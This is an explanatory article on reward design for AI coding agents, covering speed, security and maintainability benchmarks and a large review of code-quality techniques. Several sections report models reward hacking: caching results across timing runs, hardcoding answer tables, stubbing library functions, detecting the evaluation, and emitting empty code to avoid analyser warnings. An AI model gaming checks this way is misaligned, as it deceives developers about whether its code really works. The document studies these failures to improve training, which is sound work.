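Programmers kept the largest share of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, which also introduced the most security findings, at about three times the rate of shared work. A reward for surviving code would therefore have scored vibe coding higher than shared work. Baumann and colleagues suggest that programmers may have kept more of the code because they checked it less closely, but the higher survival rate could also mean that the agent's code suited the task better.

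The comparison isn't an experiment, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects. Semgrep's findings are warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, which probably makes agents look more successful than they are. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Even when users have time to write a review, they seldom mention hidden flaws. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, sorted 361 reviews of coding assistants by topic. Reviewers discussed productivity 83 times and the accuracy of suggestions 43 times, but buggy suggestions only 4 times. Comments about security concerned privacy and excessive permissions, and those about performance concerned the assistant's own response time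 and memory use. This is partly to be expected in reviews of a tool, but a company reading them would learn very little about whether the resulting code was slow or insecure.

### Insecure code that users trust

An early experiment suggested that users may not notice security flaws even while working on a security task. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours to complete several short programming tasks. Of these, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. One task was to write the function that opens files only inside `/safedir`, which CriticGPT's developers later used as an example. Others involved encrypting text and adding a record to a database.

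People with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks analysed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The researchers asked about this right after each task, about when a chat assistant might ask for a rating. A thumbs-up given then would probably have rewarded some of the insecure code.

The participants who did best gave the assistant more precise instructions, for example by specifying which functions to use or asking only for small helper functions. Most were students, the control group was small, and current models are far more capable than Codex was in 2022.

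Other evidence on whether assistants make code less secure is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, people wrote C code with or without an assistant. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that those with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs, while Perry and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive. Perry and colleagues also found mixed effects on their own C task, so the programming language may matter. The 2024 paper cites a replication that measured the assistant's suggestions rather than what people did with them. In that replication, the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

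The SWE-chat figures are consistent with Perry and colleagues' experiment and come from much newer agents and real projects, but they don't come from random assignment and don't measure users' confidence. The finding that assistants make people overconfident therefore has weaker support than the finding that AI-written code often contains security flaws.

### Costs that outlast the first month

Some problems affect a whole project and build up over months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project. They compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had been similarly active in the preceding six months, and measured how much more the adopters changed.

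Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases lasted. Complexity still rose after the researchers accounted for changes in development speed. A statistical model suggests that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed development. If so, the extra work falls on whoever works on the code next, including agents extending their own code.

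If these programmers had been asked for a rating after four weeks, they would have given it when they were most productive. When their work later slowed down, the company would have had trouble turning the slowdown into a reward, because any of the hundreds of edits the programmers had accepted could have caused it.

The estimates hold only if the adopters would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to start a large feature, which would bring a burst of code and more complexity even without Cursor. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time, not the effect of using any AI. Most adoptions also came before the current generation of agents, which may add less complexity, or may produce so much more code that total complexity still rises.

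## Adding speed and cost to the reward

Reward models are poor at judging a program's speed from its text, and users may not notice for years that a program is slow. A developer who wants fast code can instead run each attempt, measure the resources it uses, and include the measurement in the reward.

### How far AI-written code lags behind expert code

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2025) tests coding agents on 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. Each task is based on a change in which an expert made a slow operation faster. The agent gets the library as it was before that change and a slow script, which it has to speed up without breaking the library's tests. Its score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script 5 times faster and the agent makes it 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 0.24.

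The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225 overall, mostly because it missed large speedups. It beat the expert on 43% of the tasks and achieved a smaller speedup than the expert did on another 47%. But the overall score is a harmonic mean, so a few very low scores can pull it down sharply. An agent that equalled the expert on 497 tasks and failed one where the expert's version was 1,000 times faster would score only 0.33. GPT-5.2 beat the expert more often, on 52% of tasks, but scored 0.148.

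Agents often missed the experts' gains by working on the wrong code. More than 68% of those gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents that fell short of the expert also tended to stop after 30 to 50 actions, although the limit was 100.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a similar benchmark with 102 tasks from ten codebases. An attempt succeeds if it passes the tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. A winter update (GSO, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to succeed on 25% of the tasks.

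The gap also exists for shorter programs. *EffiBench-X* (2025) tested 26 models in six programming languages, and the best one reached about 62% of human efficiency. More recently, *RLPF* tested models on PerfCodeBench, where each task is to rewrite a plain program to run faster. GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program for 78.1% of the tasks and matched or beat an expert on 50.7%. About a fifth of its correct programs were no faster than the plain version.

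The best models therefore often match experts, but they also often miss large speedups. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. A July 2026 audit of three such benchmarks, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that some tasks measure speed more reliably than others and that overall rankings hide remaining gaps.

### Measuring time, work and memory

The most direct measure is wall-clock time, or how long a program takes from start to finish. It depends on the machine and what else is running. *EffiBench* (2024) warned that its results could vary between hardware and software set-ups. Ma and colleagues reduced this noise by giving each test its own processor cores and memory, and their overall scores then varied by less than 0.5% between runs. They also kept only tasks where the expert's improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of the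 measurements.

Such care takes a lot of time in training, where a model may write hundreds of thousands of programs. *RLPF* timed each program once during training and took the median of three timings only for the final evaluation. A program could therefore earn extra reward because it happened to run when the machine was less busy.

Counting the instructions the processor executes avoids much of this noise, because other programs hardly affect the count. But a program executes almost no instructions while it waits for a disk, so the count doesn't reflect the delay. Dividing work among eight cores can also make a program much faster without reducing the count.

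Memory use can be measured at its peak or as a total over the whole run. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses both, and calculates the total by adding up memory use over time. A program that holds 100 MB for 10 seconds uses 1,000 MB-seconds, while one that holds 400 MB for one second uses 400, so the first program has a lower peak but a higher total. Program A's hash set takes up memory that Program B doesn't need, so a reward for low memory use alone would favour Program B.

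All these measures need inputs large enough to show a difference. On a list of 100 numbers, the time Python takes to start would hide any advantage of Program A over Program B. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated inputs that separate fast methods from slow ones. Using them in training raised a model's efficiency score from 76.9 to 79.2 on Mercury, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, but the share of correct programs fell from 90.7% to 87.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports identical figures for two different starting models trained without these inputs, and one set is probably a copying error.

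### Programs that only look fast

Feng and colleagues ran each program several times and averaged the results to reduce noise. Their model learned to add a cache that stored the answer from the first run, so later runs did almost no work. Starting a new process for each run would have removed this advantage.

In another case, the model was asked to compute Fibonacci numbers and wrote out a table of the answers up to the thirtieth. The program was fast and passed the tests, but it would crash on the thirty-first. This is worse than the slow Fibonacci function described earlier, which eventually gives the right answer.

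Agents working on whole libraries found similar tricks. Some of the agents Ma and colleagues tested made a pandas function return its input unchanged, which was fast and happened to work for the script being timed, but broke other code that used the function. Others tried to detect whether the evaluation was running or to carry results over from one timing to the next, and the researchers added checks that reject both.

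Shetty and Jain (2025) looked for such tricks in recent models' attempts at GSO. On average, they classed 30% of solutions as reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the tests. Their detector compares the model's patch with the expert's and with the tests, so the rates depend on how it distinguishes narrow optimisations from fake ones. Most of these tricks produced too little speedup to count as a success on the benchmark, but training that rewarded any speedup would have rewarded them.

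### Rewarding speed relative to other attempts

A running time of ten seconds may be excellent for one task and terrible for another, so Feng and colleagues compare each program's speed with that of the model's other attempts at the same problem. A program that fails a test gets a reward of 0. Among those that pass, the slowest gets 1 and the fastest gets up to 2.

If N is a program's instruction count, and N_slow and N_fast are the highest and lowest counts among the passing attempts, the reward for passing is

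1 + b × log(N_slow/N) / log(N_slow/N_fast), where b = min(1, log(N_slow/N_fast))

The logarithm makes each tenfold reduction worth the same amount. Suppose three attempts pass, using 1, 10 and 100 million instructions, and a fourth fails. The table compares this reward with a pass/fail reward, using the group-relative calculation described earlier.

| Attempt | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Speed reward | Advantage |
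| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million instructions | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +1.18 |
| 10 million instructions | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.51 |
| 100 million instructions | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Fails a test | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.52 |

The slowest passing program is correct, but its reward is below the group's average of 1.125, so training with the speed reward makes the model slightly less likely to produce it.

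The factor b reduces the bonus when the attempts are about equally fast. With natural logarithms, if the slowest passing program uses 1% more instructions than the fastest, the fastest gets a reward of 1.01. But GRPO undoes this by magnifying small differences between rewards, as it does with reward-model scores. Here the difference could come from a 1% measurement error.

Feng and colleagues therefore preferred RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of four passing attempts get 1.01 and the other two get 1.00, their advantages are about +0.007 and −0.007, compared with +1 and −1 under GRPO. In their experiments, GRPO improved speed faster, but later in training its correctness began to fall, while correctness under RLOO was more stable. Rounding the rewards before applying GRPO also helped.

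### Why the starting point matters

A simpler approach is to collect correct programs and train the model to imitate the fastest ones. Feng and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, sampling 100 programs per problem. On Mercury, the share of correct programs rose from 77.2% to 83.2%, but the efficiency score fell from 74.8 to 66.4. They attribute the drop to the model learning slow methods even from the fastest examples, because the few correct programs it wrote for hard problems were mostly brute force.

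They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. When every pair consisted of two correct programs, one fast and one slow, the model's correctness on another benchmark, EvalPerf, fell from 77.5% to 74.7%. Such pairs contain no wrong programs for the model to learn to avoid.

Their final method starts with DPO, using mostly pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and then applies the speed reward with RLOO. Averaged over the two benchmarks, correctness rose by 10.2 points and efficiency by 7.8. DPO alone raised efficiency by 6.4 points, most of the total gain.

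In one successful example from Feng and colleagues, their model chooses a method that it describes as taking time proportional to n log n over a nested loop. The program finds positions in a sorted list quickly, but then inserts each new number into a Python list, which can require moving every later entry, so the total number of moves can still grow with n². Those moves are fast, so the program may do well in a timing test anyway.

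### Correctness as a gate

Du and colleagues instead add up separate scores to reward Afterburner, their family of models for improving existing programs. The reward is 0.2 times a format score, plus 0.5 times a correctness score, plus 0.3 times an efficiency score. If g is the fraction of time or memory saved, the efficiency score is tanh(g), which levels off for very large changes.

Suppose the original program is correct and takes 10 seconds. A correct rewrite that takes 2 seconds cuts the running time by 80% and gets a reward of 0.65, while a correct rewrite that takes 10 seconds gets 0.45. A wrong rewrite gets −0.3 however fast it is, because Du and colleagues set the efficiency score to zero when a program fails the tests.

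This means a program gets no reward for speed unless it is correct. With these weights, a wrong program would score below a correct one even without this rule. The rule matters most when every attempt fails, because without it the wrong program that finished soonest would get the highest reward, and GRPO would push the model towards failing quickly.

A gate prevents a wrong program from outscoring a correct one, but it doesn't determine how much reliability a model should give up for speed. In an earlier example, a model got Program B's double loop right in 95% of attempts and Program A's faster hash-set method right in 85%. The table shows how often the hash-set method would have to be right to match the double loop's average reward under each scheme. It assumes the hash-set method gets the full speed bonus, the double loop gets none, and failed attempts run but give a wrong result.

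| Reward | Wrong | Correct but slow | Correct and fast | Required success rate of the fast method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Afterburner | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 73% |
| Feng and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 48% |
| RLPF | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.26 | 4% |

All three speed rewards would favour the hash-set method at 85%, which is probably what most users with long lists would want. But Feng and colleagues' reward would also favour a fast method that fails half the time, and RLPF's would favour one that fails 19 times out of 20. Developers who can test an attempt and try again may accept this. Accepting it is much riskier if the tests miss bugs, because some failures will then reach users.

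### Training on runtime in RLPF

*RLPF* gives some reward even to programs that fail, so that a model can learn from tasks it can't yet solve. An attempt without a usable program gets −0.05, one that doesn't compile gets 0, one that crashes gets 0.05, and one that runs but gives a wrong result gets 0.10. A correct program gets at least 0.15.

Each task comes with a plain baseline program and a faster one written by an expert. A correct program's reward is mainly the share of the running-time gap between these two that it closes. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the model's program closes 6/8, or 0.75, of the gap. It also gets 0.16 for beating the baseline, for a total of 0.91. It would get another 0.10 if it matched the expert's program.

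The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 PerfCodeBench tasks in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python. They tested it on 306 tasks of kinds not in the training set, such as decoding packed data or adding up numbers in parallel.

| Reward used in training | Correct (%) | Correct and faster than baseline (%) | Matches or beats expert (%) | Share of correct programs not faster than baseline (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
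| No further training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 26.5 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 36.6 |
| Runtime only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| RLPF | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 15.0 |

Training on correctness alone produced many more correct programs, but more than a third of them were no faster than the baseline. Rewarding runtime alone produced fewer correct programs but the same number of fast ones. RLPF did best on every measure and needed only about 8% more computing time than training on correctness alone.

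The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding speed, because the correctness-only run also lacked the partial rewards for failed programs. When the researchers removed these partial rewards from RLPF, only 39.5% of its programs were correct and 31.0% were faster than the baseline. This version produced fewer correct programs than correctness-only training and about the same number of fast ones. The speed reward therefore seems to have raised the share of correct programs that were fast, but by itself it didn't increase the number of fast programs.

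Removing either of the small bonuses also lowered correctness to about 40%. It is surprising that a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert would matter so much. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences between runs may explain part of RLPF's lead. They acknowledge that these results can't show that every component is necessary.

Some of the speedups were also tiny. Of RLPF's 142 programs that beat the baseline, 27 did so by less than 5%, and a few of these may have beaten it only because of timing noise. On one kind of task, 18 of 19 programs beat the baseline but on average closed only 1% of the gap to the expert. Most of the gains were substantial, however, and the median speedup among the 142 programs was 4.77 times.

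The benefit carried over only weakly to other problems. On the EffiBench-X problems that both the original and the trained model solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster on average, and the paper doesn't establish that this difference is statistically significant. RLPF also depends on an expert program for each task, but using GPT-5.4's correct programs as the reference worked almost as well, with 50.3% of programs correct and 42.8% faster than the baseline. Developers may therefore not need experts to write every reference.

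### Long reasoning and length penalties

Reasoning also takes time and costs money. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a pass/fail reward gives the same score to a correct solution of 300 tokens and one of 6,000. On easy problems, a model may keep checking an answer that is already correct, which researchers call overthinking.

The original form of GRPO can encourage long wrong answers because it averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000, so the longer answer is discouraged less per token. Among correct answers, short ones are encouraged more per token. Dividing by the same fixed number for every attempt removes this bias.

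Developers can also subtract a penalty for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.02. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning then reduce it by 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If they raise it from 97% to 98% on an easy problem, the model should learn to stop early, with little loss of accuracy. If they raise it from 30% to 55% on a hard one, the model should keep going. But if they raise it from 60% to 66%, the model still learns to stop, which lowers accuracy by 6 points.

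Here too, the penalty should apply only to correct answers. Otherwise, when every attempt at a hard problem fails, the shortest failure gets the highest reward, and the model learns to give up quickly. When all the attempts are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.0001 per 1,000 tokens pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as one of 0.02. A developer who wants a gentle penalty therefore has to use a method without that division, such as RLOO.

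Shorter reasoning can also lead to slower code. In Feng and colleagues' successful example, the model first described the slow method, explained why it was slow, and then looked for a better one. A length penalty could remove this step, and a test on short inputs wouldn't reveal that the code had become slower. Afterburner instead uses more computation to produce faster code, rewriting a program up to ten times in the main results. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the program will be used. If a minute of extra reasoning turns Program B into Program A, the faster program makes up that minute by its second run on a list of 100,000 numbers. On a list of 100, where Program B takes 0.00005 seconds, it would take more than a million runs.

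## Checking maintainability and security as well as correctness

Developers can measure a program's speed by timing it. It is harder to measure whether a program is secure or easy for other programmers to change, and a model in training can game those measurements too.

### Working code that attackers can exploit

The most direct way to measure security is to attack the program. In BaxBench, models write the server side of web applications. The benchmark tests whether each program works and runs prepared attacks against it. These attacks, mentioned in the first section, succeeded against around half of the working programs. Kadam, whose review cites that result, stresses that a security score has to include functionality, because a program that does nothing is trivially secure. One earlier study found that many techniques for securing code cut a model's combined score for working, secure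 programs by more than half.

SusVibes gives coding agents tasks from real projects. In its original results, 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure, so at most about a fifth of the working solutions were secure. Most working solutions remained insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

Kadam later ran current models on SusVibes. The leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks, compared with at least 45% for the earlier agent. Current agents may solve more tasks overall, in which case a larger share of their working code is secure than these two figures suggest.

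### Code that gets harder to extend

Poor maintainability causes problems only when somebody changes the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote for the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation or any tests.

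One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python can pass the first checkpoint, but it will have to rewrite much of the program at the second.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It gives each function a mass of

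CC × √(lines of code)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is roughly one plus the number of branches and loops. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has a 100-line function with a CC of 12 and two 25-line functions with a CC of 4. Their masses are 120, 20 and 20, so erosion is 120/160, or 0.75.

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a harsh standard, because tests from earlier checkpoints carry forward, so one early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only each checkpoint's new tests count, and 66.8% when only the tests of basic features count.

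Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the basic features, at 65.8%, but its code had an average erosion of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5. A reward based on tests of those features would have been nearly equal for the two agents.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and the human projects' code got worse less often and by smaller amounts. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the starting point but didn't slow the decline. They also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the initial improvement. In the abstract, the largest reduction is about a third for both measures, but a later passage gives 62.3% for erosion.

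Some sources cite different figures, from an earlier version with 20 problems. For example, TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* gives 17.2% as the best pass rate.

Neither measure shows how much longer the next change will take. An agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting a function with a CC of 12 arbitrarily in two, which might make the code harder to read. Kadam also cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity measures added little information beyond the functions' length.

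### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's standards into a score

The maintainer study described earlier, by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), needed people to review every change. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, maintainers write down their standards once so that software can apply them to any number of changes. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task.

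| Standard | How FrontierCode checks it |
| --- | --- |
| The change does what the task asks | Runs tests, sometimes after a language model has adapted them to the agent's function names or wording |
| It breaks nothing and follows basic style rules | Runs the project's own build and style checks |
| Its new tests are useful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| It leaves unrelated code alone | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
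| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | Asks a language model to assess the change against a written criterion |

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from accepting the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if the criteria have a total weight of 10 and a change fails only a non-blocking readability criterion with a weight of 2, it scores 80%.

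One task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error stream, and to use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The printed text is the same for now, but if a colleague later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. This fragile code would pass an ordinary test of the printed text, but it fails one of the task's blockers.

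Before using a task, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution and checks that a good but unusual solution doesn't fail. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to all wrong verdicts in another.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds security and performance tasks and has 43% more blockers. Some criteria measure thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code, the agent may also have to fix the same bug in a similar part that the prompt doesn't mention. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning setting.

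| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

A change that clears every blocker can still score below 100%, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The score doesn't show how many of the other attempts failed for incorrect behaviour and how many for poor design.

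Cognition wrote the grading system, runs the evaluation, and competes in it with SWE-2. There is no obvious sign that this helped SWE-2, which fell from third place in version 1.1 to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared on version 2.0. But outsiders can't easily check the grading, since Cognition said when it launched the benchmark that it didn't plan to release the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition, so it isn't an independent check. Epoch AI does note that a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online, which gives some protection against gaming.

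### Static analysers and empty code

Tasks like FrontierCode's take too long to write for a training set that needs many thousands of them. Using a static analyser takes much less effort. It reads code without running it and reports places that match known faults, such as a database query built by pasting in whatever a user typed. Developers can return the report to the model and ask for a revision, or subtract points from the reward for each warning.

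Static analysers work well for faults that have a recognisable form. They won't detect that Program C can pair a number with itself, and an ordinary one wouldn't normally flag Program B's two loops. They also miss many security flaws. According to Kadam, the analyser CodeQL found 27 of 120 human-confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. Another analyser, Bandit, flagged 28–46% of the AI-written programs it checked, while CodeQL flagged 9.1–17% of the same programs, so the size of a penalty would depend heavily on which analyser a developer chose.

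An empty file gets no warnings from a code checker. When researchers developing REAL, a training method for code quality, rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty code or only comments. Other studies in Kadam's review found that deleting code earned a perfect maintainability score, and that reviewers rejected some fixes that satisfied CodeQL.

Adding points for correctness may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose half the reward is for passing the tests and half is for quality, and the quality score starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for each warning. An empty file has no warnings, so it earns 0.5. An honest attempt with six warnings earns 0.2 for quality, plus 0.5 if it passes. The honest attempt earns more on average only if it passes more than 60% of the time, so on hard problems the model would learn to write nothing. A correctness gate, like the ones used with speed rewards, avoids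 this.

One feedback loop in Kadam's review showed GPT-4o a few warnings at a time and kept a revision only if it passed the tests and didn't score worse. After ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the pass rate rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

However, a gate can still let flawed code through. A program that stores the expected answers passes the tests and may get no warnings from the analyser. Analysers can also miss the removal of a safeguard, because the remaining code may not match any known fault. In another study Kadam cites, checking each revision with an analyser raised the rate of hidden security decline from 12.5% to 20.8%.

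### Written criteria and AI judges

An AI judge can apply standards that are hard to express as a pattern, such as whether a function's name describes what it does. FrontierCode uses one to check readability and conventions.

Some standards are fairly definite, such as using `LOG_WARNING` for every line of a warning. Readability is harder to judge because it is a matter of opinion. In a study Kadam cites, language models' readability scores for Java correlated at only 0.25 with human ratings, slightly below the 0.31 of an older statistical model. For Python, the correlation was 0.02.

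Models could game such a judge by changing how the code looks. In one test, every judge gave different scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or extra comments, even when it was told to write tests first. Judges also prefer longer explanations of code, while developers prefer shorter ones. A model trained on these scores might learn to write more comments, whether or not they help. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for the effect of length.

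More specific criteria are harder to game, but they cover less. Reward models such as Themis can instead learn to judge readability from examples, though they have the weakness on unfamiliar code described earlier.

### A reviewer trained on developers' reactions

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that learns from the company's engineers what to criticise in code. It uses two fine-tuned Llama models, each with 70 billion parameters. The first lists possible problems with a code change's readability, structure or error handling, and the second scores each problem from 0 to 10. The system discards problems that score low or break a set of hand-written rules, and shows engineers the rest.

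To train the first model, the researchers collected about 6,000 code changes with comments from human reviewers. Many comments were unhelpful, so a language model sorted the good ones from the bad and rewrote the good ones as clear reasons. This left about 5,000 examples for the first model to imitate. That model then wrote several reviews of each change. Developers were reluctant to compare whole reviews, so an AI judge trained on their feedback scored every problem the reviews raised. The researchers turned these scores into 8,400 pairs of better and worse comments and trained the first model on them with DPO.

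In one example, a change added the same logic for choosing ranking settings to two files, and the system flagged the duplication. Tests wouldn't have caught it, since both copies worked.

More than 5,000 engineers at Meta have access to the system, and its weekly helpfulness rating has stayed at about 60%. The rating doesn't account for problems the system never mentioned. A reviewer trained on engineers' comments and reactions will also tend to miss the problems those engineers miss, and it may learn to favor points that are easy to agree with over ones that take an hour to verify.

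Meta built the system to advise engineers, and Wong and colleagues don't describe using it to reward a model that writes code. The system receives only the changed lines and a few lines around them, so it could detect the duplicated logic because both copies were in the same change. It couldn't detect code that an agent copied from an unedited file, so rewarding the agent for getting few complaints could encourage that kind of copying.

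### What 628 studies measured

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code, including prompts, feedback from tools and training methods. The studies dated from July 2021 to October 2026. The techniques improved the quality they targeted in 76% of cases, but only 70 studies measured any quality other than the target and correctness. Of the techniques that improved their target, nearly three in ten had no reported results for correctness, and about another quarter had lower, mixed or unchanged correctness.

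These gaps make the successes hard to interpret. A method that reduces security warnings may also make the code slower or harder to read, and a study that counts only warnings would miss this. Training studies were a little more thorough about correctness, which 114 of 124 measured, but only 15 measured a quality that the training wasn't meant to improve.

### Why equal budgets change the verdict

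Many techniques call the model several times, for example to write a program, criticise it and revise it. Studies often compare the result with a single attempt, which gives the technique an advantage unrelated to its design.

Suppose 30% of a model's programs get no analyser warnings, and a technique that uses eight calls raises this to 80%. A developer could instead use the eight calls to write eight separate programs and keep one without warnings. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one such program is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the technique would be worse than trying eight times.

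Kadam used this method, called best-of-n sampling, as the baseline. It generates n programs and keeps the one that ranks best on a score based mainly on analyser warnings. Kadam tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, two Gemma 4 models and gpt-oss-120b, with budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls.

Best-of-n matched or beat most of the techniques:

| Technique | Result against best-of-n at equal budgets |
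| --- | --- |
| Asking for quality in the prompt, planning first, self-criticism, a second model as reviewer, or retrieving relevant examples | No better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures the ranking didn't use |
| Revising the code until the analyser is satisfied | Better only on analyser warnings |
| Fine-tuning the model | Better only on analyser warnings |

Asking for quality didn't work well with a single call either. It led to more analyser warnings and hardly changed complexity or the judges' scores.

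### Why the measure has to be independent

The measures outside the ranking were complexity, two AI judges, and two security benchmarks, BaxBench and CWEval. Without them, revising code until it passed the analyser would have looked like the best approach, because it produced the fewest warnings. But one of the judges rated the code from this approach lower on every model.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the programs without warnings are secure, compared with 40% of those with warnings. Picking from eight attempts instead of one raises the share without warnings from 30% to 94%, but the share that is secure only from 43% to 49%. Someone who measured the result with the same analyser would report a gain of 64 points, although the share of secure programs rose by only 6.

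Best-of-n has this weakness too. On both Gemma models, the programs it chose failed more hidden tests as the number of samples grew. For the two models with the highest initial correctness, almost every technique also lowered scores on HumanEval+, a widely used set of programming problems. Revising with the analyser lowered them by up to 9.94 points, even though each revision had to pass the visible tests.

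These losses may not be typical. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique clearly changed correctness. Kadam suggests that HumanEval+ is a special case, because the models have probably seen its problems and were already solving nearly all of them.

### Sixty-six techniques against repeated sampling

Kadam also compared 66 techniques with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Most were either among the most cited of their kind or had reported some of the largest gains. Although 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt, only 1 was better than best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 were worse.

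That one success could easily be luck. If all 66 techniques were exactly as good as best-of-n, we would expect between one and two to exceed the margin by chance. But the other 65 aren't necessarily inferior, because for 43 of them the difference was too small to tell.

Measurement was a problem here too. Security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. About half of the efficiency techniques made programs run faster without reducing the number of instructions, so some of those speedups may have been timing noise.

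### How far to trust the comparison

Kadam is the sole author of this preprint, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened the abstracts, decided which papers qualified and extracted their results. Kadam reviewed these decisions but overturned none at the abstract stage, so an independent check matters. An engineer who hadn't seen the model's decisions repeated a sample of them and agreed with 91.4% of those about abstracts and 80.1% of those about full papers.

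They agreed less often, 79.1% of the time, on whether a technique had raised or lowered a quality. Allowing for that error rate, the share of techniques that improved their target could be between 55% and 82%. Kadam also couldn't obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 papers that passed the first screening. The matched-budget experiments don't depend on these counts, though the choice of the 66 techniques partly does.

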